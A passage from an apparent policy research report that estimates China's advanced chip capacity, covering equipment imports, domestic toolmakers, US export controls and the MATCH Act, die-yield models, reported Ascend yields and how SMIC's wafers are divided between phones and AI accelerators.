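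Industry spending totals don't match the customs records either. Silverado's *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* (2025) gives imports of $49.2 billion for 2024, up 17%, so imports in 2023 were about $42 billion. It also gives China 34% of the world's equipment spending in 2023. Worldwide equipment sales that year were $106.3 billion, according to the industry association SEMI, as cited in *Dominance by Design*, Stewart's 2025 testimony to a US congressional commission. China's share of that is about $36 billion, or about $6 billion less than its imports.

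SEMI's spending figure is $6 billion lower than the import figure, although it should be higher because it includes Chinese-made tools. The customs categories probably cover items that SEMI leaves out, and the two sources may count a sale at different times. The choice of series alone can change an estimate by 15% or more.

Toolmakers' financial accounts are a third source of evidence. Patel and colleagues found in 2025 that many key suppliers earned well over 40% of their revenue in China. At ASML the share was about a fifth, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Such accounts identify the country but rarely the customer or the process, so they can show that China is buying a lot of etch tools but not whether SMIC has them.

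All these totals are much larger than what advanced logic needs. Going from 20,000 to 100,000 advanced wafers a month, the goal that Nikkei Asia reported, would take $12–20 billion of equipment at the assumed cost, which is less than 40% of China's equipment imports in 2025. The cost of equipment therefore doesn't rule out the official target. A record year for imports is also weak evidence of growth at 7 nm, since advanced capacity could double or stay flat without changing the total much.

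### What Chinese toolmakers can replace

Import data miss a growing part of the market, because Chinese fabs are buying more of their tools from Chinese suppliers. The main ones for etch and deposition are AMEC, Naura and Piotech. AMEC is strongest in plasma etch and has been moving into deposition. Naura has the widest range, with etch tools, metal deposition tools, furnaces and cleaning tools. Piotech specialises in deposition, chiefly plasma-assisted chemical vapour deposition and atomic layer deposition.

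Domestic toolmakers supplied 10–15% of the Chinese market before allied export controls tightened. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that their share rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, and is now 40% in etch and thin-film deposition.

Chinese toolmakers' share of the market is clearly rising, but 25% may be too high. Stewart reports that 19 listed Chinese toolmakers had combined revenue of $9.1 billion in 2024, up from $3.2 billion in 2021. With imports of $49.2 billion, that would be a share of about 16%. Including unlisted companies such as SiCarrier would close some of the gap, and CSIS's figure may leave out some of what customs officials count. Market share also doesn't show which steps the tools perform. A fab can buy 40% of its etch tools from AMEC and Naura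 and still use foreign ones for the hardest etches at 7 nm.

Estimates based on imports depend on the share of tools that Chinese companies supply, which is uncertain. If they supply 30% of etch tools by value, total purchases are 1.4 times imports, and if they supply 50%, total purchases are twice imports.

James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, notes that China's toolmakers outsell the American company KLA in etch and deposition, but this is weak evidence of their strength because KLA mainly makes inspection equipment. They are much further behind in lithography. James reports that they are aiming for five DUV scanners a year, against ASML's 130. On the earlier assumptions, each year's five scanners would support another 15,000 advanced wafers a month if they worked as well as ASML's, so their quality matters much more than their number.

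An essay in American Affairs (2026) argues that the era of Chinese ascendancy in chipmaking equipment has arrived. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, argues that China is still constrained by gaps in lithography, high-end metrology (the tools that measure and inspect the wafer) and the leading edge. The two views can be reconciled, since China has real substitutes for many foreign etch and deposition tools but not yet for the best scanners and inspection equipment.

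The step counts above are consistent with the conclusion of *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does* (Yu, 2026). If a fab can make finer patterns by adding etch and deposition steps, it can make better chips without better scanners, but at a higher cost per wafer.

### Why a purchased tool may not add capacity

Much of the equipment China buys makes older chips. Silverado reads the 2025 import record as evidence of expansion in mature chips (28 nm and above), and Stewart describes the build-out as mostly mature. Memory makers are also large users of these tools, because modern flash memory chips need very deep etches through stacks of films. A jump in etch purchases could therefore come from a flash memory plant rather than a fab that makes AI accelerators.

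Chinese companies also buy tools years before they need them. According to Patel and colleagues, the United States tends to announce controls on a predictable schedule, and its allies follow months later or not at all, which gives buyers time to place rush orders. They say CXMT, the memory maker, stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected to be blacklisted. The United States had still not blacklisted it as of September 2025. Tools bought for fear of losing access may not add capacity until much later, so an analyst who assumes a fixed delay of about a year will first overestimate capacity and then underestimate its growth when imports fall.

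SMIC's high utilisation doesn't rule out a stockpile of tools. The rate James reported compares wafers processed with SMIC's stated capacity, and presumably neither number includes tools in a warehouse or tools installed on a line that lacks an essential machine. In the example fab, a shortage of inspection tools could leave all 240 other tools partly idle.

Finally, etch and deposition tools need regular cleaning and new parts, because etch chambers corrode and deposition chambers build up films on their own walls. Stewart points out that controls on parts and technology would restrict this frequent maintenance. In the formula, poor maintenance reduces the hours running, which lowers capacity in a way that purchase records would not show. If the example fab's etch tools ran 450 hours a month instead of 600, its capacity would drop from 20,000 wafers to 15,000.

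### The 2026 rules and the MATCH Act

The United States tightened its tool controls in 2026 mostly through letters to individual companies, including letters that restricted shipments to two Hua Hong sites. The Star's *US companies to halt AI chip shipments to China* (2026) explains that these "is-informed" letters let the Commerce Department impose licence requirements on specific companies without a long rule-making process. The Hua Hong restrictions have little direct effect on a capacity estimate because the company's planned advanced line is small.

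Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*, called the letters a welcome first step but thought they would have no effect unless they also covered the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. The department also planned to tighten controls in 2026 on the sub-systems inside chipmaking tools, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier.

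The MATCH Act, a bill that Republican congressman Michael Baumgartner introduced in April 2026, would go much further. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, a release from his office, describes a ban on selling immersion scanners and cryogenic etch tools (which etch very cold wafers) anywhere in China. The bill would also restrict exports and servicing to every fab of SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and the flash memory maker YMTC.

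Lawmakers later softened the part on cryogenic etch. Tom's Hardware considers this a narrow concession, because existing rules already restrict shipments of those tools to advanced fabs.

The version offered for the House defence bill in June, Baumgartner's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), gives allies 240 days to adopt matching controls, with one possible 60-day extension. After that, Washington would have to extend its own controls to the allies' tools. The amendment counts remote diagnosis, software updates and training as servicing. It also treats Chinese toolmakers as restricted facilities and directs officials to consider controls on parts such as electrostatic chucks, which hold the wafer in place, and radio-frequency power generators, which drive the plasma. Etch and deposition tools need both parts, so such controls could make it harder for AMEC, Naura and Piotech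 to build the machines meant to replace American and Japanese ones.

Each provision would change a different input to the estimate:

- A sales ban would stop the number of immersion scanners from growing, apart from any that China makes itself.
- A servicing ban would gradually reduce the hours that existing tools run.
- Controls on parts would slow the growth of domestic etch and deposition tools.

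The sales ban would probably matter least in the first few years. If China takes a fifth of the 130 scanners ASML sells each year, it would receive about 21 more during a 300-day grace period, even without rushing its orders. Under the earlier assumptions, those scanners could support more than 60,000 advanced wafers a month if they all went to advanced fabs. China's share of ASML's scanners may differ from its share of revenue, but the estimate of 21 would have to be much too high for scanners to be scarce by 2027.

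Supporters of the bill put more weight on servicing. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, argues that DUV scanners need constant attention from the engineers who build them, and that ending this servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* is sceptical of export controls in general but accepts that they can work for tools, which are heavy, made in small lots, and hard to install and maintain.

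There are good reasons to expect less from restrictions on tool support. American companies have needed a licence to support advanced Chinese fabs since October 2022, but SMIC has expanded its advanced lines anyway, so it evidently keeps its American etch and deposition tools running well enough. Scanners are harder to keep running because their optics and stages need more precise upkeep, and ASML is the only supplier of the best ones. CSIS also considers controls a source of short-term relief at best, since they push China to develop its own technology.

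The controls can't be solely to blame for China's success in replacing foreign tools, which weakens that last argument. China would have tried to replace them anyway. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that China's state-backed fund invested in AMEC in 2015, well before the controls, and that Chinese companies made the most progress in sectors without controls.

The bill also isn't law. It is attached to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, and IO+ reports that Senator Ruben Gallego said in early December 2026 that it might slip to 2027 because it was too broad. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France and other EU members have backed Dutch opposition to it.

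An estimate for 2027 should therefore leave existing capacity roughly where it is. Estimates for 2028 and later should add a scenario in which scanners run fewer hours each year, and should assume slower growth in domestic tools if the controls on parts survive. The purchase data would also become harder to interpret. Imports would probably surge before the deadline as companies stocked up, then collapse, and neither change would be good evidence of how many wafers the fabs were processing.

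## How many working accelerators does each wafer give?

One of SMIC's 300 mm wafers probably gives about nine finished Ascend 910Cs, though reported yields imply anywhere from six to twelve. It may give two or three times as many Ascend 950s, because their dies are much smaller. Most of the uncertainty comes from the reported yields, because sources often don't make clear what they were counting.

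### Fitting dies on a wafer

The usual approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is:

Dies per wafer ≈ π × d² ÷ (4 × A) − π × d ÷ √(2 × A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge.

The 910C's two logic dies measure 665.61 mm² each, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. At that size, the first term is 106 and the second is 26, which leaves 80 dies per wafer. CSIS also gets about 80 by counting how many rectangular dies fit on the circular wafer. Morgan Stanley used 78, according to Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, so this input is uncertain by only a few percent.

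Epoch AI estimates that the 950's two compute dies are roughly 400 mm² each, and the formula gives 143 dies of that size per wafer. The die is 40% smaller, and the wafer holds 79% more of them. This is slightly more than the areas alone would suggest, because smaller dies waste less space at the wafer's edge.

### From defects to yield

The simplest yield model treats defects as landing on the wafer at random, independently of each other, and assumes that a single defect ruins a die. The share of dies with no defects then follows from the Poisson distribution:

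Die yield = exp(−A × D)

D is the defect density, usually given per square centimetre, so A × D is the average number of defects per die. With an average of one defect per die, 37% of dies have none. Yield falls exponentially with area. If half of all dies of some size work, a quarter would work at twice the size and about 6% at four times the size.

A fab can therefore make phone chips quite well and still struggle with accelerators. Epoch AI uses the example of Huawei's 137 mm² Kirin 9020 phone chip. If 70% of those dies work, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work at the same defect density.

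Real defects aren't independent, though, because a scratch or a badly processed patch of the wafer produces many of them close together. For the same number of defects, clustering leaves more working dies, since extra defects on an already ruined die do no further harm. Murphy found as early as 1964 that the Poisson formula badly underestimated the yield of large chips, according to *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* (Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Dshkhunyan).

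Suppose a wafer averages 1.2 defects per die. If the defects fall evenly at random across the wafer, 30% of dies have no defects. But if half the wafer averages 0.2 defects per die and the other half 2.2, the halves yield 82% and 11%, and the whole wafer yields 46%.

Murphy's model does the same thing with a smooth spread of defect densities:

Die yield = ((1 − exp(−A × D)) ÷ (A × D))²

The negative binomial model adds a parameter, α, for how strongly defects cluster:

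Die yield = (1 + A × D ÷ α)^(−α)

A low α means heavy clustering. Bogdanov and colleagues give a typical range of about 0.3 to 7, and clustering practically disappears when α exceeds 4 or 5. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for packages with several dies, also uses this formula. Nobody has published an α for SMIC.

The middle column of the table uses the same defect density, 0.18 per cm², for every model. The last column shows the yield each model implies for 400 mm² dies if 30% of 665 mm² dies work.

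| Model | Yield of a 665 mm² die at 0.18 defects per cm² | Yield of a 400 mm² die if the 665 mm² die yields 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poisson | 30% | 49% |
| Murphy | 34% | 47% |
| Negative binomial, α = 2 | 39% | 45% |
| Negative binomial, α = 1 | 45% | 42% |

Accounting for defect clustering raises the predicted yield of a large die when an analyst starts from a known defect density or a smaller chip, but lowers the predicted yield of a small die when the analyst starts from a larger one. The Poisson formula, which assumes no clustering, therefore gives a higher yield for the 950 when the estimate starts from the 910C, though only by seven percentage points.

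### The Ascend 910C and 950

At a die yield of 30%, 24 of the 80 dies on a wafer work, enough for 12 two-die packages. Industry sources told CSIS that roughly 75% of 910Cs survived packaging in early 2025, so the wafer gives 9 accelerators. Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80% in its memory calculations, which would give 9.6 accelerators per wafer.

This assumes that Huawei tests the dies first and pairs only good ones. If it joined untested dies at random, only 9% of pairs would have two good dies, and the wafer would give fewer than three 910Cs. According to *Chiplet Actuary*, multiplying wafer, die, packaging and test yields works for an ordinary chip but not for a package with several dies, which is more complex to manufacture. A failed package can waste two good logic dies as well as its HBM.

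In the Poisson model, a 30% yield on a 665 mm² die implies 0.18 defects per cm². The same density on the 950's 400 mm² dies would give a yield of 49%, or 69 good dies out of 143. With two dies per accelerator and a 75% packaging yield, that's 26 accelerators per wafer. The table repeats the calculation for the other reported yields.

| Yield of the 665 mm² die | Defects per cm² | Finished 910Cs per wafer | Finished 950s per wafer at the same density |
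| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.24 | 6 | 20 |
| 30% | 0.18 | 9 | 26 |
| 40% | 0.14 | 12 | 31 |

Going from the lowest yield to the highest doubles the number of 910Cs but increases the number of 950s by only about half. Smaller dies make Huawei's output less sensitive to SMIC's defects, and outside estimates less sensitive to errors in the assumed defect density.

Since each 950 is weaker than a 910C, the gain in computing power is smaller than the gain in chip count. Nine 910Cs are worth about 7 H100s and twenty-six 950s about 13, a little under twice as much.

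All the figures for the 950 assume that its process has the same defect density as the 910C's, which may well be wrong. SMIC made its 910C dies on N+2, while the 950 uses the newer N+3. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart a Kirin 9030 phone chip made on N+3 and found that its finest wires were 32.5 nm apart, 19% closer than on N+2. Wires that close need quadruple patterning, which adds masks and leaves less room for error when SMIC aligns one layer with the next. The extra steps create more chances for a defect, at least until SMIC has more experience with the process.

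If N+3 has twice the defect density, the yield of a 400 mm² die drops to 24% and the wafer gives about 13 accelerators. That is still more accelerators than a wafer of 910Cs gives, but slightly less total computing power. If SMIC has halved the defect density instead, the wafer gives about 37.

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicts low yields for data-centre chips on N+3, because they are much larger than phone chips and the process is new. But in *The $100 Billion Question*, TechInsights expects that smaller dies joined by advanced packaging would give reasonable yields and large volumes. The 950 falls between these cases, because each of its dies is much smaller than a 910C die but still nearly three times the size of the Kirin 9030.

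Shrinking a die doesn't reduce every kind of yield loss. Some dies have no random defect but miss their speed or voltage targets, and fabs sometimes scrap whole wafers. If a third of all dies were lost in ways that don't depend on size, a 30% yield at 665 mm² would imply a yield of only about 41% at 400 mm², compared with 49% if all losses depended on size.

### What sources have reported

Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes yields, so every figure comes from anonymous sources or an analyst's estimate. The earliest two come from a Reuters story in the Taipei Times (2024), which reported that low yields had forced Huawei to cut its 910B production targets. TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) summarises a more optimistic Financial Times report that better yields had made the Ascend line profitable for the first time. Digitimes repeated that report, so the two articles count as one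 piece of evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* cites a later Bloomberg figure for Cambricon's chips.

| Date | Chip | Yield | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | Ascend 910C | About 20% | One person briefed on the results, in Reuters (Taipei Times) |
| November 2024 | Ascend 910B | About 50% | Unnamed sources, in Reuters (Taipei Times) |
| February 2025 | Ascend 910C | Nearly 40%, up from 20% a year earlier; target of 60% | Two unnamed people, in the Financial Times (TrendForce) |
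| Early 2025 | Ascend 910B die | About 20% fully working | Industry sources (CSIS) |
| 2025 | Ascend 910B | 30% in 2025, rising to 70% by 2027 | Morgan Stanley's estimate (Zafar) |
| Late 2025 | Cambricon's largest dies | About 20% | Bloomberg (Tom's Hardware) |

### Why the figures conflict

The sharpest disagreement is between CSIS and the Financial Times, which published within weeks of each other. CSIS's sources said the newspaper's higher yield figure was wrong and that the true yield was still 20%. CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have counted dies that work with reduced performance. That would explain the whole difference if 16 of the 64 dies per wafer that CSIS counts as less than fully working were usable, which seems quite plausible.

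Chipmakers routinely sell partly defective dies. An AI chip has many copies of the same computing core, so a manufacturer can switch off a faulty one and still sell the chip. Nvidia plans for this by building in spare parts and electrical fuses that it can blow after manufacture. According to CSIS, roughly 41.5% of dies were free of defects when Nvidia moved its processors to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020. But Nvidia sold its flagship of that year, the A100, with only 108 of its 128 processing blocks active, so many dies with defects still sold at full price.

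As a rough example, suppose cores cover 60% of a 665 mm² die and the designer can sell a die with one faulty core. At 0.18 defects per cm², 62% of dies have no defects outside the cores, and 84% have at most one defect in the cores. Together, these give a yield of 52%, compared with 30% if only defect-free dies could be sold.

Huawei may not benefit much from selling degraded chips because, according to CSIS, its customers have little interest in them, unlike Nvidia's. That could change if accelerators stay scarce. Tom's Hardware notes that some of Cambricon's failed dies could also go into lesser products. A forecast that includes these dies should also assume less computing power per chip, or the estimate will be too high.

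Reuters' two yield figures, 50% for the 910B and 20% for the 910C, are odd because both chips use the same logic die. The lower figure may describe finished packages. If half of the dies work and good ones are paired after testing, a packaging yield of 40% would bring the overall yield down to 20%. That packaging yield would be poor, but Huawei was still sending out samples at the time. The 20% figure could also come from early dies that SMIC hadn't yet learned to make well.

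The Financial Times's 40% figure has the same ambiguity. A wafer gives 12 finished 910Cs after packaging losses if 40% is the die yield, or 16 if the figure already includes those losses. Epoch AI also notes that many of the 910C's logic dies reportedly came from TSMC, so a yield for finished 910Cs might not describe SMIC's wafers alone.

Yields normally rise as a fab gains experience, which could explain part of the spread. The Financial Times describes yields doubling within a year. CSIS gives reasons to expect slower progress at SMIC, which lacked inspection and measurement tools and had made relatively few wafers to learn from.

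The 20% yield that Bloomberg reported for Cambricon doesn't necessarily mean that SMIC had made no progress by late 2025, because die size could explain it. A process that yields 30% on a 665 mm² die would yield about 21% on an 850 mm² die, which is close to the largest size a scanner can print. A yield quoted for a whole process is even harder to use, because it doesn't specify a die size. According to a press report reposted on the forum SemiWiki, SMIC's 5 nm-class process was expected to yield about 30%. If that figure refers to a 140 mm² phone chip, it implies 0.86 defects per cm², almost five times the density it would imply for a 665 mm² die.

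Phone chips offer a partial check on the Ascend figures. CSIS puts SMIC's yield on Huawei's phone processors at 50–70%. Scaling this yield from a 137 mm² Kirin to an Ascend die implies 3–18% with the Poisson formula and 11–26% with the negative binomial model (α = 2). A yield of 20% falls well within the second range, while a strict yield of 40% would require phone chips to yield about 80%. This only modestly favours CSIS's figure over the newspaper's, because the phone and Ascend yields both came from CSIS.

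Reuters also wrote that advanced chips need yields above 70% to be commercially viable. That can't be a general rule for the yield of defect-free dies this large, because Nvidia's chips at TSMC had far lower yields and sold very profitably.

For 2025, 20–40% is a sensible yield range for the 665 mm² die, and 30% is a convenient middle value. Morgan Stanley's estimate isn't strong evidence for that midpoint, because it was a projection and Zafar took it from a snippet of the bank's report shared on social media. If only fully working dies count, the lower half of the range is more likely.

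### Checking published claims

Twenty thousand wafers hold 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, before any loss. At a 30% yield, 480,000 of them would work. Patel and colleagues wrote that SMIC would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to produce millions of Ascend dies per month, but making 2 million good dies a month would take about 83,000 wafers at that yield. That is more than SemiAnalysis expects SMIC's entire advanced capacity to be in 2027.

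The article's figure is probably in millions of dies per year. At a 30% yield, 20,000 wafers a month give 5.8 million good dies a year, and the article's other claims fit that reading. For instance, it states that a single-digit percentage of SMIC's capacity could produce more than a million dies. Nine percent of 60,000 wafers a month would give just over a million a year even at a 20% yield.

Zafar's article has a similar error. It gives Morgan Stanley's estimate of SMIC's AI chip revenue in 2025 as RMB58.5 million, at RMB50,000 per 910B, which works out to 1,170 chips. The revenue figure makes sense only in billions, because the same estimate has SMIC processing 7,000 wafers a month, which at 78 dies per wafer and a 30% yield gives about 164,000 good dies a month.

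The calculation also works in reverse, from a claimed output to the wafers it would need. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, or nearly 2.5 million good dies in total. That takes about 6,500 wafers a month at a 40% yield, 8,700 at 30% and 13,000 at 20%. Even 13,000 is less than a third of SemiAnalysis's own figure of 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of that year. If Nikkei Asia's sources are right that China was making fewer than 20,000, then 13,000 would be about two thirds of the country's output or more, and Huawei's phones would have had to compete for the rest.

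## How many wafers go to phones, laptops and other chips?

Huawei's phones probably used about 13,000 of SMIC's advanced wafers a month in 2025, almost twice the 7,000 that Morgan Stanley expected AI chips to get. Phone chips are the main reason the allocation share in the output equation is well below 100%. Managers and officials can change that share quickly, and they don't publish it.

### What competes for the advanced lines

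Fortune's *China's chip advances stall as U.S. curbs hit Huawei AI product* (2024) cites a person familiar with Huawei's business, who said the company needed tens of millions of Kirin phone processors a year and aimed to make hundreds of thousands of Ascends. Huawei also uses Kirin chips in laptops and tablets. Some Ascend chips go into cars, in a driver-assistance computer called the MDC 810.

Phones and accelerators compete on both of SMIC's main advanced processes, N+2 and N+3.

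Huawei's Kunpeng server processors and its network switch chips would also need many wafers if SMIC made them. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC makes both, with shell companies placing the orders for the switch chips. They say that moving the switch chips to SMIC would significantly reduce the number of wafers available for Ascends. If they are right, a crackdown on shell companies could lower Ascend output by forcing that move, even if it didn't affect SMIC's tools.

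TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) lists Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin as accelerator designers that use N+2 alongside Huawei. Their wafers count towards the allocation share in an estimate of China's total output, but have to be subtracted in an estimate of Huawei's output.

### Subtracting Huawei's phones

The wafers needed for phones are:

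Wafers per month = phone chips per year ÷ (12 × dies per wafer × die yield)

A wafer holds about 528 dies of 120 mm². At a 60% yield, making 50 million of these chips a year would take about 13,000 wafers a month.

Actual figures for 2025 imply nearly the same answer, about 47 million Kirin chips. Counterpoint Research's *Global Smartphone AP-SoC Market Share* gives HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design arm, 3–4% of the world's phone processors in each quarter of 2025. Phone makers shipped 1.26 billion phones that year, according to IDC figures in Jiemian's *China smartphone shipments fall 0.6% in 2025; Huawei retakes top spot*. Because Counterpoint rounds its shares to whole percentages, the true number of Kirin chips could be between 41 and 54 million.

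Huawei's phone sales are consistent with this. Omdia's *Mainland China's Smartphone Market Declined 1% in 2025* (2026) reports 46.8 million in mainland China alone. TechInsights' *Huawei Struggled in Smartphone Upselling in Q2 2025* (2025) reports that Huawei shipped 14.2 million phones worldwide in the second quarter of 2025, while Counterpoint's share implies roughly 12.6 million Kirin chips. The gap may mean that about a tenth of Huawei's phones used other companies' processors, but rounding alone could explain it.

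The die size depends on the phone. The Kirin 9020 measures 137 mm², and Ahmad and Wagner found that its successor, the 9030, measures about 140 mm². Wccftech's *Huawei Kirin 9020 continues to use SMIC 7nm process* reports a teardown finding that the 9020 is 15% larger than the Kirin 9010, so the 9010 is about 119 mm². Mid-range phones often use other chips, such as the Kirin 8020, which TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 8020 Floorplan Analysis* (2025) found in the Nova 14 Pro and Ultra. An ideal estimate would multiply each model's shipments by the die size of its chip, but public figures don't split Huawei's shipments by model.

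The table shows the wafers needed each month for 47 million chips if they were all one size, using the 50–70% phone yields that CSIS reported.

| Die | 50% yield | 60% yield | 70% yield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 119 mm² (Kirin 9010) | 14,700 | 12,200 | 10,500 |
| 137 mm² (Kirin 9020) | 17,100 | 14,200 | 12,200 |

A mix of the two sizes at 60% comes to about 13,000. Phones shipped in 2025 used wafers that SMIC started roughly six months earlier, but this lag barely affects the estimate because Huawei's phone volumes were fairly steady.

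Huawei says it has shipped over 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026). This provides another check on the phone estimate, since Counterpoint's market shares imply about 110 million phone chips between the start of 2024 and the middle of 2026. "Over 100 million" could easily mean 130 million. But if Huawei had only just passed 100 million in October 2026, the phone estimate would be too high, probably by a fifth or more, given that Huawei's total also covers late 2023, the third quarter of 2026 and other devices.

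### Stacked phone chips

Phones may need more silicon from late 2026. TechNode's *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026) describes a chip with two stacked layers of logic and 238 million transistors per mm², up from 155 million. According to TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*, the chip's "core die area" is 62.5% of its predecessor's.

That phrase is ambiguous, but the increase in density would shrink the same circuit to 65% of its former area, so 62.5% probably describes the footprint of the whole chip. Two layers of that size would use 25% more silicon per phone than before.

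The increase in wafers could be larger. TechSoda quotes Taiwanese professor B.W. Yang as saying that Huawei has favoured bonding whole wafers together. A fab that bonds wafers before cutting them can't choose which dies to pair, so a defect in either layer ruins the chip. If the 140 mm² Kirin 9030 yields 60%, each wafer gives about 270 working chips. At the same defect density, the stacked design gives about 195 per wafer used, before any bonding losses. The same number of phones would then need nearly 40% more wafers. An analyst who sees only a smaller chip in a teardown would wrongly conclude that phones were freeing up capacity.

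### Laptops, tablets and other accelerators

No comparable shipment figures are available for Kirin laptops, so this estimate rests on assumptions. If Huawei sells 2 million of these laptops a year, each with a 200 mm² chip made at 50% yield, the chips require about 1,100 wafers a month. Five million tablets a year with phone-sized chips would add about 1,500 wafers a month. Even if both volumes doubled, laptops and tablets would use far fewer wafers than phones.

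Cambricon matters more for 2026. It aims to deliver 500,000 accelerators that year, including up to 300,000 of its top chips, the Siyuan 590 and 690, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. At the reported 20% yield, a wafer gives about 12 working dies if the dies are close to the maximum size. The top chips alone would then need about 2,100 wafers a month if each chip uses one die, or 4,200 if each uses two, plus extra wafers to cover packaging losses.

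TrendForce warned in December 2025 that competition for N+2 could sharply limit this plan. It said that restrictions on equipment and spare parts left SMIC little room to expand, and that switching to Chinese tools was making its lines less stable. Demand is also rising. TrendForce expected Chinese chips to supply 79% of the country's AI server market in 2026, up from 66% in 2025 (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). Chips designed by internet companies account for 23 percentage points of the 2026 figure, so some of Huawei's largest potential customers also compete with it for wafers.

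Adding up the uses gives a rough picture of 2025.

| Use | Wafers per month | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei phones | 10,500–17,000 | 47 million chips at 50–70% yield |
| Huawei laptops and tablets | 1,000–3,000 | Assumed volumes |
| Ascend | 6,500–13,000 | SemiAnalysis's forecast of SMIC's dies, at 20–40% yield |
| Other accelerators | 1,000–2,000 | Assumed; Cambricon's whole 2025 output would need about 900 if every unit had one very large die |
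| Total | 19,000–35,000 | |

This total fits within Nikkei Asia's estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity, under 20,000 wafers a month, only if almost every use is near the bottom of its range. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 45,000 is for the end of the year. If capacity doubled steadily during 2025, the average was about 34,000, which the uses in the table could fill only if most were near the top of their ranges. A capacity between the two published figures fits best, but unknown products or idle tools could account for a higher one.

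The allocation share is just as uncertain. Morgan Stanley's 7,000 wafers, which Zafar says are mainly for Ascends, would be 35% of a 20,000-wafer total but 16% of 45,000. The bank expected AI chips to get at most 18,000 wafers a month by 2027, or about 23% of the capacity that SemiAnalysis forecast for that year. Applying a share derived from a low capacity estimate to a high one inflates the result. For instance, 35% of 45,000 is almost 16,000 wafers for AI chips, more than twice Morgan Stanley's number.

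### Which chip earns more from a wafer

Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that SMIC gave Ascends a fairly low share of its capacity because small phone chips made better business sense. The main reason is yield. A wafer of Kirin 9020s at 60% yield gives about 275 working chips with a combined area of about 37,700 mm², while a wafer of Ascend dies at 30% yield gives 24 working dies with less than half that area.

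Whether phones also bring in more money depends on prices. Morgan Stanley valued a 910C at RMB110,000, so the nine finished 910Cs from a wafer are worth RMB990,000, the same as 275 phones at RMB3,600 (about $500) each. Huawei's flagship phones cost well over that, and many of its mid-range ones cost less. At a 20% Ascend yield, a wafer produces only six 910Cs, and phones bring in more at any price above RMB2,400. This compares revenue, not profit, and both products need expensive parts from other suppliers.

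Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with HBM. If a wafer gives 26 of them, each phone would have to bring in about $1,900 to match the accelerators' revenue per wafer. With half as many accelerators per wafer, the figure would still be about $950. The business case for using wafers for phones was therefore reasonable in 2025, but it looks weak for 2026 if Huawei can get memory for the extra accelerators.

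Huawei also has more at stake in this choice than SMIC, because foundries normally charge by the wafer, so the customer bears most of the loss from a low yield.

### Evidence that the share moves

The clearest reported shift came in early 2024, when Huawei slowed production of its Mate 60 phones to make more Ascend AI chips, according to *AI chip demand forces Huawei to slow smartphone production*, a Reuters report carried by iTnews Asia. Three people said a single facility made both the phone chips and the Ascends, and two of them said low yields were holding back its output. Buyers complained of month-long waits for a Mate 60, and Chinese carmakers delayed flagship models because of production problems with Huawei's MDC 810 driving computer.

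The report doesn't say how many wafers moved or when the change began, but its sources said Huawei hoped the arrangement would be short. Counterpoint's later data are consistent with that. HiSilicon's share of phone processors rose from 2% in the first quarter of 2024 to 4% in the third, though growing capacity or new phone models could also explain the rise. Huawei was still China's top phone seller in the first two weeks of 2024, even though it had slowed its phone business.

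*America's semiconductor restrictions are biting in China* (Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan, 2025) reported that the Chinese government had begun intervening in how SMIC's output was distributed and was trying to give Huawei priority. TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* and Asia Business Daily's *China Faces AI Chip Shortage Amid U.S. Restrictions* (2025) repeat that report, so they add no independent evidence.

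If Huawei gets priority for wafers, it could use the extra ones to make Kirin phone chips instead of AI accelerators. China's AI chip output would fall if Huawei made more Kirins with wafers that would otherwise have gone to Cambricon.

### Will phones give way?

Patel and colleagues argue that China could make fewer phone chips and more AI chips. TSMC can still make phone processors for Chinese brands such as Oppo and Xiaomi, so China doesn't need SMIC to meet its demand for phones. The researchers see no strategic reason for Huawei to keep making so many phone chips. Halving Huawei's phone output would free about 6,500 wafers a month, enough for roughly 700,000 910Cs or 2 million 950s a year if memory were available. For comparison, Epoch AI's median estimate of Huawei's total output in 2026 is 1.5 million accelerators.

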